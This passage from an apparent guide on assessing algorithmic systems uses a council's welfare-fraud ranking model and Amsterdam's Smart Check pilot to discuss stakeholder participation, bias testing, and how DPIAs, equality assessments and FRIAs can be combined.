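The question about power matters because the groups that respond most readily to a consultation may not have the most to lose. A landlords' association might have a paid officer who can reply in an afternoon. A claimant with depression might not open the consultation letter, although a wrongly suspended payment would hurt her far more than it would hurt any landlord.

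Leslie and colleagues include a separate exercise for deciding which stakeholders to prioritise. The council could note how badly the ranking might harm each group and how easily the group can make itself heard, then start with those at high risk who are rarely heard. These might be people with fluctuating illnesses, people who read little English, and agency workers. They also include the cleaner who is too frightened to claim, and the team would have to look for people like her through a union, a school or a food bank.

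### The team's own background

The next exercise concerns "positionality", the social scientists' term for how people's backgrounds shape what they see. Team members consider how their upbringing, education, income and work history compare with those of the people the system will affect. Nobody has to share anything private.

Suppose all five members of the council's team have salaries and savings, and none has ever claimed a benefit. They may have rated a two-week delay as a minor harm because they could cover two weeks' rent. A sixth colleague who grew up on benefits might correct them, but her experience is twenty years old and predates online claims.

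The exercise also covers hierarchy, because a junior analyst may keep her doubts to herself if the team's manager has already promised the model to the council's leader. Reflection can reveal such gaps and pressures, but the team still has to ask other people for the knowledge it lacks.

### How much influence to offer

The team then chooses how much people outside the team will take part. The first three columns of this table follow the Alan Turing Institute's booklet, and the last applies them to the council.

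| Level | What participants can do | Typical methods | The council's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Hear about decisions | Newsletters, post, app notifications | A letter tells claimants about the ranking |
| Consult | Comment on topics the team has chosen | Online surveys, short phone interviews, door-to-door visits | Claimants comment on a draft of the letter |
| Partner | Help to set the agenda and share decisions | Focus groups | Claimants and staff go through the data fields together |
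| Empower | Make decisions, with support from the team | Citizens' juries and assemblies, co-design | A jury of claimants decides whether a high score may lead to a suspended payment |

The Alan Turing Institute rates participants' control as low at the first two levels of engagement, moderate for partners and high for people who are empowered. But the method alone doesn't guarantee the level. If a council held a focus group only about the wording of a letter, the participants would have no more power than people answering a survey.

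Before inviting participants, the team should list the decisions that are still open. Early on, these might include whether to build the model, what it should predict, which data it may use and what happens to payments during a check. If the council has already signed a contract with a vendor, it should tell participants that the decision to build the model has been made.

Groups can have different levels of influence. For example, the council might inform landlords, consult investigators about the screen they will use, and treat claimants as partners.

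### Choosing a method

Amsterdam's city government has tried several ways of involving residents in its AI projects. *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, from the city's research platform openresearch.amsterdam, compares their strengths. A panel that meets regularly can come to understand a complicated system and follow it for months, but it takes a lot of time and involves few people. A survey reaches many more people but gives each of them little influence. Informal interviews in parks and community centres reach residents who would never volunteer for a panel, but they are hard to do in large numbers.

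Amsterdam also uses co-design, in which residents and designers develop a product together. For example, people with limited mobility are helping to design a route planner. Co-design suits a tool that people will use themselves better than one that others will use to rank them, but the council's claimants could co-design the letters and the appeal form.

The council would benefit from combining methods. It could start with twenty conversations at food banks and advice desks to find possible harms, then ask a panel of twelve claimants to examine these harms over six months. It could also use a survey to find out how common each problem is.

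### From a remark to a design change

The council's data team had planned to treat frequent job changes as a sign of risk. At the panel's second meeting, a warehouse worker mentions that he has had four employers this year while doing the same job, because his agency keeps switching payroll companies. The council's records show each switch as a new job.

One remark can't show how many people have this problem, so the team searches the records. It finds about 1,100 claimants whose employer changed while their hours and pay stayed the same. The team then adds an entry to the SIA:

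| Part of the entry | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Source | A claimant at the panel's second meeting, then a search of the records |
| Harm | Agency workers rank too high because a new payroll company looks like a new job |
| Who may suffer it | About 1,100 claimants and their households |
| Consequences | Needless interviews, and late rent if an investigator suspends a payment |
| Proposed change | Count a new employer only if hours or pay also change |
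| Test | Repeat the trial on old files with and without the change |

In the original trial, the model found 360 overpayments among the 2,000 highest-ranked claims. With the change, it finds 358, and the number of agency workers in the top 2,000 falls from 210 to 90, so the council would need a very good reason to keep the old feature.

Leslie and colleagues want teams to use what they learn from stakeholders to re-examine the harms they have already listed, check them with the people concerned, and find new ones. The payroll problem is a new harm, because nobody in the office knew that agencies did this. The team also revises its plan for the next round of engagement, and might invite a second agency worker to find out whether other employment practices cause similar errors.

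The team then needs to tell the panel what happened to its suggestions. The booklet has no separate step for this, but Amsterdam's rules for participation include explaining the choices made during a project "honestly and clearly". The council could send each member a list of the suggestions, with the decision on each and the reason for it. Rejected suggestions need the fullest explanation. For example, if the panel wanted claimants to see their scores and the council refused, it should tell members why before the launch is announced.

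### What the law requires

None of the main laws requires the council to run a panel like this. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, a controller must seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate", while protecting commercial and public interests and security. The Article 29 Working Party advised controllers to record their reasons if they don't ask for views or if they decide against the views they receive. If publishing the model's exact rules would help people cheat, the council could justify withholding some details, but that is no reason not to ask claimants how a suspended payment affects them.

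The EU AI Act is weaker still, because it dropped the six-week consultation in the European Parliament's draft. Recital 96 says only that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected people, independent experts and civil society organisations, so a deployer can comply with Article 27 without consulting anyone.

The British equality duty may have more effect in practice. Section 149 doesn't mention consultation, but an authority that lacks evidence about a group has to get some. If a council has no data on how deaf claimants cope with telephone interviews, the obvious way to find out is to ask them.

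Dutch welfare law is more specific, requiring municipalities to adopt rules that let benefit recipients or their representatives advise on policy proposals at an early stage, raise topics themselves, and get the support and information they need, though their role is only advisory. The explanatory notes to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the city's ordinance on its advisory council for benefit recipients, set out these requirements.

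### Whom companies actually involve

Companies that develop AI often talk to stakeholders, but mostly to customers. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared this practice with official advice. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, none of them private companies, then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them at length.

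In their guidance, the organisations gave five reasons for involving stakeholders. Twenty-six wanted to give affected people more power over decisions, and 26 wanted developers to understand the setting in which people would use the system. Twenty-two cited better anticipation of risks, 16 cited public understanding and trust, and 15 cited public scrutiny.

The practitioners had different priorities. Most said they involved stakeholders to understand their needs (58%) or concerns (52%), and 48% did so to make the product easier to use. Only 11% wanted to give the people affected by the system a say.

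In a survey of 130 people, 58% had involved typical users of their system. Only 11% had involved people affected by the system who do not use it, though 32% said their system affected such people. Similarly, 4% had involved the general public, though 28% said their system affected it. Respondents were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it.

Companies also tended to consult people late. The most common methods were prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%), which can only happen once there is something to test. None of the ten interviewees described setting a system's objectives together with its users or other affected people. Nearly all said that their own management or a client's had imposed the objectives. One interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but management was interested only in the possible bad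 press. The same person reported pressure to "try and get the answers that we want" from stakeholders.

The survey is limited because most respondents came through a paid research platform and described their own work, and the sample was largely male and based in Britain. Kallina and colleagues say their recruitment probably attracted people interested in stakeholder involvement, so practice elsewhere may be worse. The results concern commercial development, so they aren't evidence of how councils behave.

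Affected communities still matter when a council buys its model rather than builds it. A vendor might truthfully say that it "involved stakeholders throughout" even if it only showed a prototype to fraud investigators in three other cities. The council should ask which claimants took part, at what stage, and what the vendor changed as a result.

Kallina and colleagues propose using the law to change companies' incentives. An impact assessment at the start of a project could require the developer to report how it agreed the system's objective with affected communities. This would address the timing problem, since a company can't honestly report an early discussion that it never held.

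### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam involved benefit recipients before it tested Smart Check, a system very similar to the council's ranking, and they told the city to stop. The city had started designing Smart Check in 2019. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw later examined versions of the model and data on its results. Their joint account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

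When somebody applied for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decided whether the application looked suspicious enough to send to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first screening, and the city hoped it would flag fewer people and find a higher share of real errors. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, because recipients have to repay any benefits they should not have received. The city estimated that the model could spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

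The developers chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. According to the official Algorithm Register entry *Researchworthiness*, the city also carried out a DPIA and the Dutch human rights assessment FRAIA. Its data protection officer, the city's Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

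### The objection from benefit recipients

The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, their advocates and other representatives, did not approve the plan. City staff presented it to the council in the autumn of 2021, about two years after the design work began, and held two more meetings with the council.

The members got the city to reduce the number of variables and remove some that could introduce bias, including age. But in March 2022 the Participation Council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that using an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. After six months of discussions, the council stopped taking part.

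The 3% figure doesn't settle the question, because the city also wanted to find honest mistakes that could lead to debt, and caseworkers were already screening every application. But the members objected to the project itself, so changing the list of variables could not satisfy them. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that they would ever have agreed. He thought there was "too much emotion" in the group and that its members feared another scandal like the childcare benefits affair. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the members had a more practical concern. They wanted to know whether the system would be to their advantage or disadvantage.

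### The tests and the pilot

The city ran its first tests in May 2022, two months after the letter. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city chose to measure fairness by comparing the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

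The choice of measure affected how large the problem looked. The gap was considerably wider among applicants who had done nothing to justify an investigation. In that group, the model flagged 43.9% of non-Dutch people and 25.9% of Dutch people.

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased in the other direction and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

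To correct the model, the data team changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases with significant errors counted for less if the applicant was non-Western and for more if the applicant was Western. The team did the reverse for cases without such errors. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants largely disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

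Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes. A later analysis by Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had made the model less fair to full-time parents, an effect the city hadn't checked for.

The pilot then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in 2023. It lasted about three months, from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, or June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

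The first failure was partly due to the training data, in which more than half of the cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A model trained on such files will flag too many people, but the city could have corrected for this by raising the score needed for a flag. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance. If the pilot had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 of 800, and a difference of 18 people could easily arise by chance. But a pilot too small to establish bias cannot rule it out either, and de Koning acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating.

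The team wanted about another year to improve it, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions its own tests had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, was uncomfortable with this because stopping the model did nothing about the existing bias. Van der Vliet replied that the Participation Council had always known the old system discriminated. The city could have tested its caseworkers' decisions in 2019 without building anything.

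The members' general warning proved sound, although they did not predict which groups would fare badly, and one case can't show that benefit recipients are usually better judges than consultants. They also saw the problem differently. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the burden of reporting every change and officials' distrust of claimants. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied, which would have helped the council's cleaner far more than a fairer fraud check.

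### Participation for show

An organisation can consult people after it has already made a decision, then tell critics that it listened. The participants' involvement gives credibility to a decision they didn't influence. In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder and classed informing and consulting people as "tokenism" because neither guarantees that their views will count.

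The Alan Turing Institute's booklet describes a main goal of engagement as building trust and gaining a "social license", meaning that the people concerned accept the project. A team with that goal may treat opposition as a communication problem and try to explain the project better instead of changing it.

Amsterdam's own guidelines also support the critics. They present Smart Check as an example of citizen participation, in which the Participation Council gave "valuable input". They mention that the city discontinued the algorithm but omit that the council had asked the city to do so.

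Defenders of participation usually reply that organisations should do it better. The first improvement is to start earlier. Amsterdam's benefit recipients first saw the plan after two years of work, when staff already had a project to defend. Elected city councillors heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. A good time for the English council to meet claimants would be before anyone has written a business case, when the question is still how to reduce overpayments and a clearer form is as likely an answer as a model.

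Participants also need to be paid. Council staff attend workshops on a salary, while a claimant may lose a shift or have to find childcare. But a £50 fee could count as income that the claimant has to report, and this could add another change of circumstances to her record and raise her score. The council should decide how it will treat the fee before the first meeting.

Publishing a response makes it harder for the council to quietly ignore people. The council could print the panel's objections in full alongside its answers, and let the panel check the summary before publication. Such a rule would have shown readers of Amsterdam's guidelines what the "valuable input" was.

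An organisation can consult affected people and still leave its plans unchanged. Some critics therefore want those people to have the power to refuse a project. The objection to a veto is that the panel, unlike elected councillors, does not answer to all residents, and it could block a project that would help others, such as people who fall into debt after an overpayment.

Letting the panel delay a project might be a reasonable compromise. If the panel objected to the project as a whole, officials would have to stop work until elected councillors had debated the objection in public and voted on it. In Amsterdam, the city council would then have considered the March 2022 letter about a year before the pilot. Councillors might still have approved Smart Check, but they would have had to explain why.

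### Who speaks for claimants

Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024, so any committee can include only a tiny fraction of them. Some who never attended a meeting might have welcomed a system that could mean fewer home visits.

Public bodies often consult organisations instead of individuals. Wagemakers and Hielkema (2022), in *Rekenkamer kritisch*, reported that Amsterdam's audit office found this strikingly often in the city's plans, and that officials rarely explained why they had left residents out. An advice charity that has seen hundreds of cases and knows the rules is useful to the council's team, but it meets mainly people who ask for help. If half its funding comes from the council, it may also be reluctant to criticise.

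Whoever chooses the representatives gains power. Amsterdam abolished its Participation Council in January 2024 after an evaluation found that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The city did not mention Smart Check in its stated reason. Under the ordinance of January 2025, the city's executive appoints the new advisory council's members and chair. Former members of the Participation Council can't join, which gives other people a turn but also excludes those with the most experience of challenging the city.

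The new council normally has six weeks to give advice when the city requests it, and the executive must expressly consider advice that arrives on time. City staff write up the advice according to the members' wishes. This spares claimants a lot of paperwork, but it means that the organisation receiving the advice also drafts it. The original ordinance aimed for equal numbers of individual recipients and organisations. Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) changed the aim to at least six members from either group, so organisations could come to outnumber individuals.

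The English council could reduce its control over the panel by letting advice charities choose some of the members and drawing the rest by lot from claimants who volunteer. The panel would still miss people who are too ill or frightened to volunteer, so the council should continue the conversations at food banks after the panel starts.

Panel members will also disagree. Suppose the council offers to ignore changes of circumstances that result from illness if claimants tick a box to identify them. Eight of the twelve members like the idea. The other four have mental illnesses and don't want the fraud team to know. The offer would pass a vote by eight to four, but the four would bear nearly all the risk of disclosure.

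The team should first find out whether the disagreement depends on a fact it can check. If the four mainly fear that investigators will see the box, the council might be able to prevent that. If they don't want to tell the council at all, the team could test the model without any count of changes. Suppose the model then finds 348 overpayments instead of 360. The official who signs the assessment has to decide whether those 12 cases justify the disclosure, and can't do so properly if the only record of the meeting is that the panel supported the box.

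## How the assessments overlap and differ, and how to run them together

The panel's argument about the tick box belongs in several assessments. The box would create new health data, which the council has to justify in its DPIA. It would also stop the model from ranking disabled claimants too high, which the equality impact assessment (EqIA) should cover, and it might prevent a wrongly suspended payment, which concerns the right to social assistance. If three officers write these documents separately, one may recommend the box and another reject it without anyone noticing the conflict.

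The table compares the seven assessments.

| Assessment | Question | Legal status | Trigger | Who does it | Whose interests count | Timing | Do outsiders take part? | Is it public? | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | Who stands to gain or lose? | Voluntary | The organisation's own policy | Project team | Everyone affected, including people who never use the system | Design, development and deployment | Yes, in proportion to the likely impact | Optional | No legal penalty |
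| AIA | How serious are the effects, and how strict must the safeguards be? | Canada and US: government policy binds federal bodies. Colorado: check the current statute | Canada: any system that supports a decision. US: "high-impact" AI | The department or agency | Canada: mainly the department's clients | Canada: start of design and before launch | Canada: expert reviewers from Level II; public consultation earns points | Canada: yes | US: the agency must stop using the system. Canada: breach of policy, not of a statute |
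| DPIA | Does the controller need to use these data in this way? | EU and UK: compulsory | Processing likely to bring high risk | Controller | People whose data the controller processes | Before processing, including training | Data subjects "where appropriate"; the regulator if high risk remains | Optional | Fine of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover (UK: £8.7 million or 2%), or a ban on the processing |
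| EqIA | Does the system work differently for people with different protected characteristics? | Scotland and Wales: compulsory for listed bodies. England: usual evidence of due regard. Northern Ireland: separate scheme | A new or revised policy | Public authority | People with protected characteristics | Before the decision, then continuing | Yes, if the authority lacks evidence | Scotland: yes, if the policy goes ahead. Wales: if the impact is substantial. England: optional | A court may quash the decision or declare it unlawful |
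| HRIA | Which human rights could the system infringe? | Usually voluntary | The organisation's own policy | Company or public body | Everyone whose rights are at stake | Before use, then repeated | Yes, under HUDERIA | The UN principles expect public reporting | No penalty for skipping it, though infringing a right may be unlawful |
| FRIA | Whose rights does this deployer's use put at risk? | EU: compulsory from 2 December 2027 | First use of most Annex III systems | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers | People and groups the use is likely to affect | Before first use, then updated | Optional | Public bodies register a summary | Each EU country sets the penalty |
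| Bias audit | Do scores or mistakes differ between groups? | New York City: compulsory for some hiring tools. Elsewhere: mostly voluntary | The tool substantially assists hiring or promotion | Employer or agency, through an independent auditor | New York: groups by sex and race | Before use, then every year | Only the auditor | New York: a summary | New York: $500 to $1,500 per violation per day |

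No council has to do all seven assessments. An English council must write the DPIA and needs an EqIA, or something equivalent, as evidence. A council in an EU country must write the DPIA and, from December 2027, the FRIA as well.

### What the team can write once

The two EU assessments often apply to the same project. Pandit and Rintamäki (2025) report in *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* that a DPIA is necessary for 22 of the 25 high-risk uses in Annex III of the AI Act and may be necessary for the other three. They also compare the information each assessment needs and find that both cover the purpose, the data, the people concerned, the scale and place of use, any profiling, and the safeguards.

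Only the DPIA needs to state the legal basis for using personal data. On Pandit and Rintamäki's reading, the FRIA draws on some facts that a DPIA may leave out, such as how the provider developed the model, what non-personal data it uses, what staff see on their screens and which changes the provider plans.

The council can extend this sharing to all its assessments. It needs only one description of the ranking, covering the 40,000 claims, the weekly scores, the investigators' screen and what happens to payments during a check. It also needs only one list of affected people, which should start from the SIA's definition because that is the widest. The team can then mark which people each assessment covers. Starting from the DPIA's data subjects would leave out the landlord and the cleaner who is too frightened to claim. The EDPB template has a field for what the DPIA leaves out and why, where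 the council can state which document covers the landlord.

A shared list is most useful for safeguards. Suppose the DPIA, the EqIA and the FRIA all rely on the council continuing to pay rent during a check. If the finance department later cancels this, a team with one list has to reopen all three assessments. With separate lists, the DPIA might still record a low risk because of a safeguard that no longer exists.

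### One finding in several assessments, and one in only one

Almost any of the assessments could reveal that the model ranks people with fluctuating illnesses too high. A DPIA team could find this by testing whether the model needs to count each claimant's changes of circumstances. An EqIA team might hear about the problem from a disability charity and ask whether the council can justify using that count. An FRIA team could list these claimants as an affected group. A bias audit would detect the problem only if the council knew which claimants were disabled.

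This repetition is useful because each assessment contributes something different. The DPIA shows that the model would miss 12 overpayments without the count, the EqIA raises the legal question, and the panel brings out the four members' fear of disclosure. The council needs all three findings to decide about the box.

Now suppose the data team's copy of the old files includes 9,000 people who stopped claiming years ago, with notes about their debts and illnesses. The model will never score these people, so a bias audit won't include them, and a team looking for people affected by the use of the ranking has little reason to list them. An EqIA team would probably look only at current claimants. The DPIA covers the former claimants because the council is processing their data, and it might lead the data team to delete the notes or leave out the oldest files.

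The cleaner's case is the opposite. The ranking affects her even though the council holds no claim from her. An organisation that dropped either the DPIA or the SIA because the other seemed to cover most of it would miss one of these two harms.

### The legal tests

The council can reuse facts across the assessments more easily than conclusions, because each assessment applies a different test. Suppose the council keeps the count of changes but continues paying rent during checks. This lowers the rating for social assistance but doesn't settle the other two tests. The DPIA must still show that the count is necessary and that 12 overpayments justify using it, and the equality duty still requires the decision-makers to consider the effect on disabled claimants.

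The tests differ partly because the laws have different origins. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) describes the Act as product safety regulation with a concern for individual rights, whereas the GDPR directly protects rights over personal data.

Pandit and Rintamäki argue that necessity and proportionality also apply to the FRIA, although the Act does not directly use these terms for it. Even if they are right, the two assessments test different things. The council may need claimants' files to look for overpayments without needing a model to read them. It should assess whether it needs the files and whether it needs the model, and can use the same trial results for both.

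### The responsible bodies

If the council buys its model, it writes the DPIA as controller and the FRIA as deployer. The vendor, as provider, must examine the training data for bias. Neither can take over the other's duty, and the vendor can't have "due regard" to equality on the council's behalf. A merged form should therefore name who is responsible for each answer. Otherwise the council may sign the vendor's statement that "the model has no bias" as if it had checked this itself.

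The party required to carry out an assessment may also lack the power to act on what it finds. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) draws on interviews with 26 privacy professionals in 17 countries. One pointed out that a deployer has to write the FRIA but may be unable to fix a system built by a more powerful provider. If the council finds that the count of changes is harmful and the vendor refuses to remove it, the council can only change how investigators use the scores or stop using the product.

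### The moment each duty begins

Suppose the data team copies the old files in March, councillors approve the project in June, the first trained model is ready in September and the ranking goes live in January. The council needs a DPIA before March and must consider equality before the vote in June. It can't measure the model's bias until September, and it must complete the FRIA before the launch in January.

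If the council completed one combined form in December, it would be in time for the FRIA but nine months late for the DPIA and six months late for the EqIA. The team therefore has to open a combined form at the start and add to it, with a date and a decision for each part.

### A workable order

The following order would suit the council's project. A council can leave out the assessments that do not apply to it.

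1. Before anyone writes a business case, the team talks to claimants and advice charities and answers the SIA's opening question, whether to build a model at all. The alternatives it considers, such as a clearer claim form, become evidence on necessity for the DPIA.
2. The team holds one meeting to decide which assessments apply and records its reasons. A score from the Canadian questionnaire can help it decide how much work the project deserves, but a low score does not remove a legal duty. The team also checks that the law allows the council to use the old files.
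3. Before copying any files, the team writes a DPIA for the experiment and starts the EqIA. These two affect each other, because the council can't monitor the ranking by disability unless it collects data that the DPIA has to justify.
4. Before councillors approve the project or sign a contract, they read the draft EqIA and the vendor's answers about bias. The team also checks that the council's plan is compatible with the purpose for which the provider sells the model, which Pandit and Rintamäki treat as a yes-or-no question. A model sold for choosing files to review may not be suitable for suspending payments.
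5. After training, the team measures bias. The results help to show whether the council can justify each feature in the EqIA, how accurate the scores are in the DPIA, and who faces specific risks in the FRIA. The team also updates the SIA in case the model's target has changed.
6. Before launch, the team completes the DPIA, EqIA and FRIA, using the HRIA's tests of severity to rate the harm to each right. One official then reads the whole file and decides. The timetable should leave up to 14 weeks for consulting the data protection regulator, in case a high risk remains.
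7. Three months after launch, the team reviews all the assessments in one meeting and replaces its estimates with real figures. It repeats this whenever the council retrains the model or the benefit rules change.

The bias results may mean the team has to start again. If the ranking finds few overpayments after the team removes the features that harm disabled claimants, the council should reconsider the clearer claim form.

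### Forms that already combine assessments

With the DPD en xarxa template from Catalonia, a team describes the data, the AI system and the organisations involved only once, and says early on whether a less intrusive method could achieve the same result. It then completes a separate part for each assessment it needs.

The risk ratings also stay separate. In the DPIA part, the team rates security risks by impact and probability. In the FRIA part, it combines the probability of harm with people's exposure to it, and combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to reverse it. The DPIA part takes up about 40 of the template's 64 pages and the FRIA part only five, partly because data protection law has more detailed rules to check. Still, a tired team could easily treat the last five pages as an appendix.

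Mantelero's guidance for EU-funded researchers merges the FRIA with the ethics review that their projects already undergo. It provides one questionnaire for researchers and another for the reviewers who check their work. The traditional ethics review did not focus specifically on fundamental rights, so the merger adds them to an existing procedure and gives somebody outside the project a reason to examine them.

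The process log that The Alan Turing Institute wrote for the Department for Business and Trade combines assessments more loosely, by keeping a record of each in one place. The guide mentions the public sector equality duty among "other considerations" beyond its own principles, so a team should add its EqIA to the log rather than assume the bias self-assessment covers it.

*EU AI Act unpacked #6* (Freshfields, 2024) advised that an organisation could carry out the DPIA and FRIA within one assessment. In the EU, however, a joint form will not replace the official FRIA template. Under the amended Article 27, as reproduced by RGPD, that template must leave room for material from a DPIA, but a Catalan council that used the joint form would still have to copy its answers into the template.

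A compulsory template can help protect rights. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025), from a research centre in Ireland, warned that different national formats for the FRIA could undermine protection in AI products sold across the EU.

### The dispute over a single form

Many of the professionals Wairimu and colleagues interviewed wanted to combine at least some assessments. Of the 16 who gave views on FRIAs, eight discussed combining them with DPIAs. One expected to save time and money by widening the DPIA. Another complained of "assessment fatigue" and preferred to build on a process the organisation already had.

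Supporters also expect a better analysis. One interviewee said that a combined assessment could show how one risk makes another worse. It could also expose contradictions. For example, the council's DPIA might state that the council does not collect data on ethnicity, while its EqIA promises to monitor the ranking by ethnicity every three months. On a single form, the two statements would be a few pages apart, so the conflict would be easier to notice.

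However, somebody still has to read the completed form. The department published the Canadian employment insurance assessment with contradictory answers about whether the system was connected to others.

The interviewees were more doubtful about combining all the assessments into one. Of the 23 who discussed a single "holistic" assessment of privacy, security, human rights and other matters, eight named benefits and 13 named challenges. One feared it would run to 100 pages, and another that it would become "too high level to be properly useful". Wairimu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding people who can assess several subjects well. Their sample was small and mostly Western. Only five interviewees said they had carried out an FRIA, so many of these views are predictions.

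Critics' more serious fear is that the narrowest legal test will become the standard for the whole form. That test is most likely to be the DPIA's, because organisations know the DPIA well and can be fined for skipping it. If the council's combined form has one box for "people at risk" and the data protection team lists only data subjects there, the landlord will be missing from the FRIA as well. If the form also has a single box for overall risk, good encryption might help to bring the rating down to "low", although it does nothing for a claimant whose payments stop. Mantelero similarly objects to folding the FRIA into the DPIA because rights other than data protection get very little attention in most DPIAs.

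This argument affected the 2026 amendment to the AI Act. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that some industry groups wanted to abolish the FRIA, and that there was a risk during the negotiations that DPIAs would in effect replace it. ECNL opposed this because DPIAs are unpublished and, in practice, do not fully cover fundamental rights. It supported the final compromise, which allows cross-references but keeps the FRIA. EDPB's *114th Plenary meeting* (2026) reports that the EU's data protection regulators took a similar position on the whole bill in January 2026, backing simpler administration as long as it did not reduce the protection of fundamental rights.

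The critics' objection is right for a form with one conclusion but much weaker for a shared file with separate conclusions. Wairimu and colleagues likewise recommend assessments that are "integrated but modular". The council could use the same description, list of people and safeguards across the assessments, but give each legal test its own page, answer and signature. One interviewee suggested software that opens a section only when the project meets the criteria for it, which would keep the file short for a parking chatbot. The council would have to set those criteria carefully, because it could miss a harm if the relevant section never opened.

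Regulators have yet to settle how far organisations can merge the FRIA and DPIA. The European Commission and the EDPB are writing joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act, and the conference slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* list the two assessments among the topics. In June 2026, *A view from Brussels*, a column from the privacy professionals' body IAPP, suggested that the final version could come by the end of the year. No draft seems to have appeared by early December. Until the guidelines are final, an EU council that merges the two assessments should make sure each regulator can find everything it needs without reading the part meant for the other.

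### Harms that can fall between the assessments

A team that completes every form may still overlook the effects on its own colleagues. The ranking changes the investigators' work, and the vendor's software might record how many files each investigator closes and how often they disagree with the score. A DPIA would cover those records because they are personal data, but not necessarily a heavier workload. An FRIA could cover workload, since the EU Charter protects fair working conditions, but none of the FRIA's six headings mentions staff.

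Workload also determines whether the other safeguards are realistic. If reading a whole file takes 90 minutes, 2,000 checks a year will take investigators 3,000 hours, or about two people's working time, before they interview anyone. If the council uses the ranking as a reason to cut the team to one investigator, that person will not have enough time to provide real human oversight. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) recommends that organisations track workload while they use a system, and that worker representatives get enough information to test whether safeguards work in practice.

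The same paper also recommends tracking the resources a system consumes, and points out that Article 27 does not require an FRIA for every cloud contract or data-centre investment. The SIA and the Canadian questionnaire cover the environment, but a project team sees only its own small share of the environmental impact. Ranking 40,000 claims probably uses little electricity. But if hundreds of councils rent larger models from the same data centre, each could truthfully report a negligible effect while nearby residents experience the combined effect.

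Many companies also deal with human rights and environmental risks separately or not at all, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Companies must live up to their human rights, climate and environmental responsibilities* (2026). This finding is about business in general, not AI. The council could at least ask its vendor how much energy and water the whole service uses and include the answer in the SIA.

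Groups that no law lists are harder to find, because people may not think of them as groups. The agency workers whose payroll company keeps changing have no protected characteristic in common, so a bias audit would compare them with other claimants only if somebody suggested it. The team can look for such groups by collecting the claims that the model wrongly flagged, checking what they have in common, and asking the panel who the claimants might be. This would also help to find people in cheap rented rooms, whom a human rights assessment could cover but might not identify.

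Each assessment also covers only one system, while a claimant may deal with several. Suppose the benefits ranking leads to a wrongly suspended payment and the claimant falls behind on her council tax. A second model, in the debt department, then prioritises her for collection because she has missed a payment. Both teams could have assessed their own model properly, and the debt team would record its model's prediction as correct. To find this harm, someone has to follow a few claimants through both departments.

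## Whether project teams can assess their own systems

Neither the benefits team nor the debt team has much reason to follow claimants through the other's department. The work would take weeks, and any harm it uncovered would count against the team's own model. Critics see this as a general weakness of impact assessments, because most of the rules let the organisation that wants a system judge it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

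1. The project team decides what the assessment covers.
2. The team has an interest in the project going ahead.
3. People outside the organisation seldom see the result.
4. The assessment will therefore rarely stop or change a bad project.

### Interviews with people who do the assessments

Some of the most direct evidence comes from *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, for which researchers at Karlstad University in Sweden interviewed 26 privacy professionals between February and April 2025. Most of the interviews lasted an hour or more. The group included data protection officers, consultants, lawyers, engineers and an auditor, with between four and 29 years' experience.

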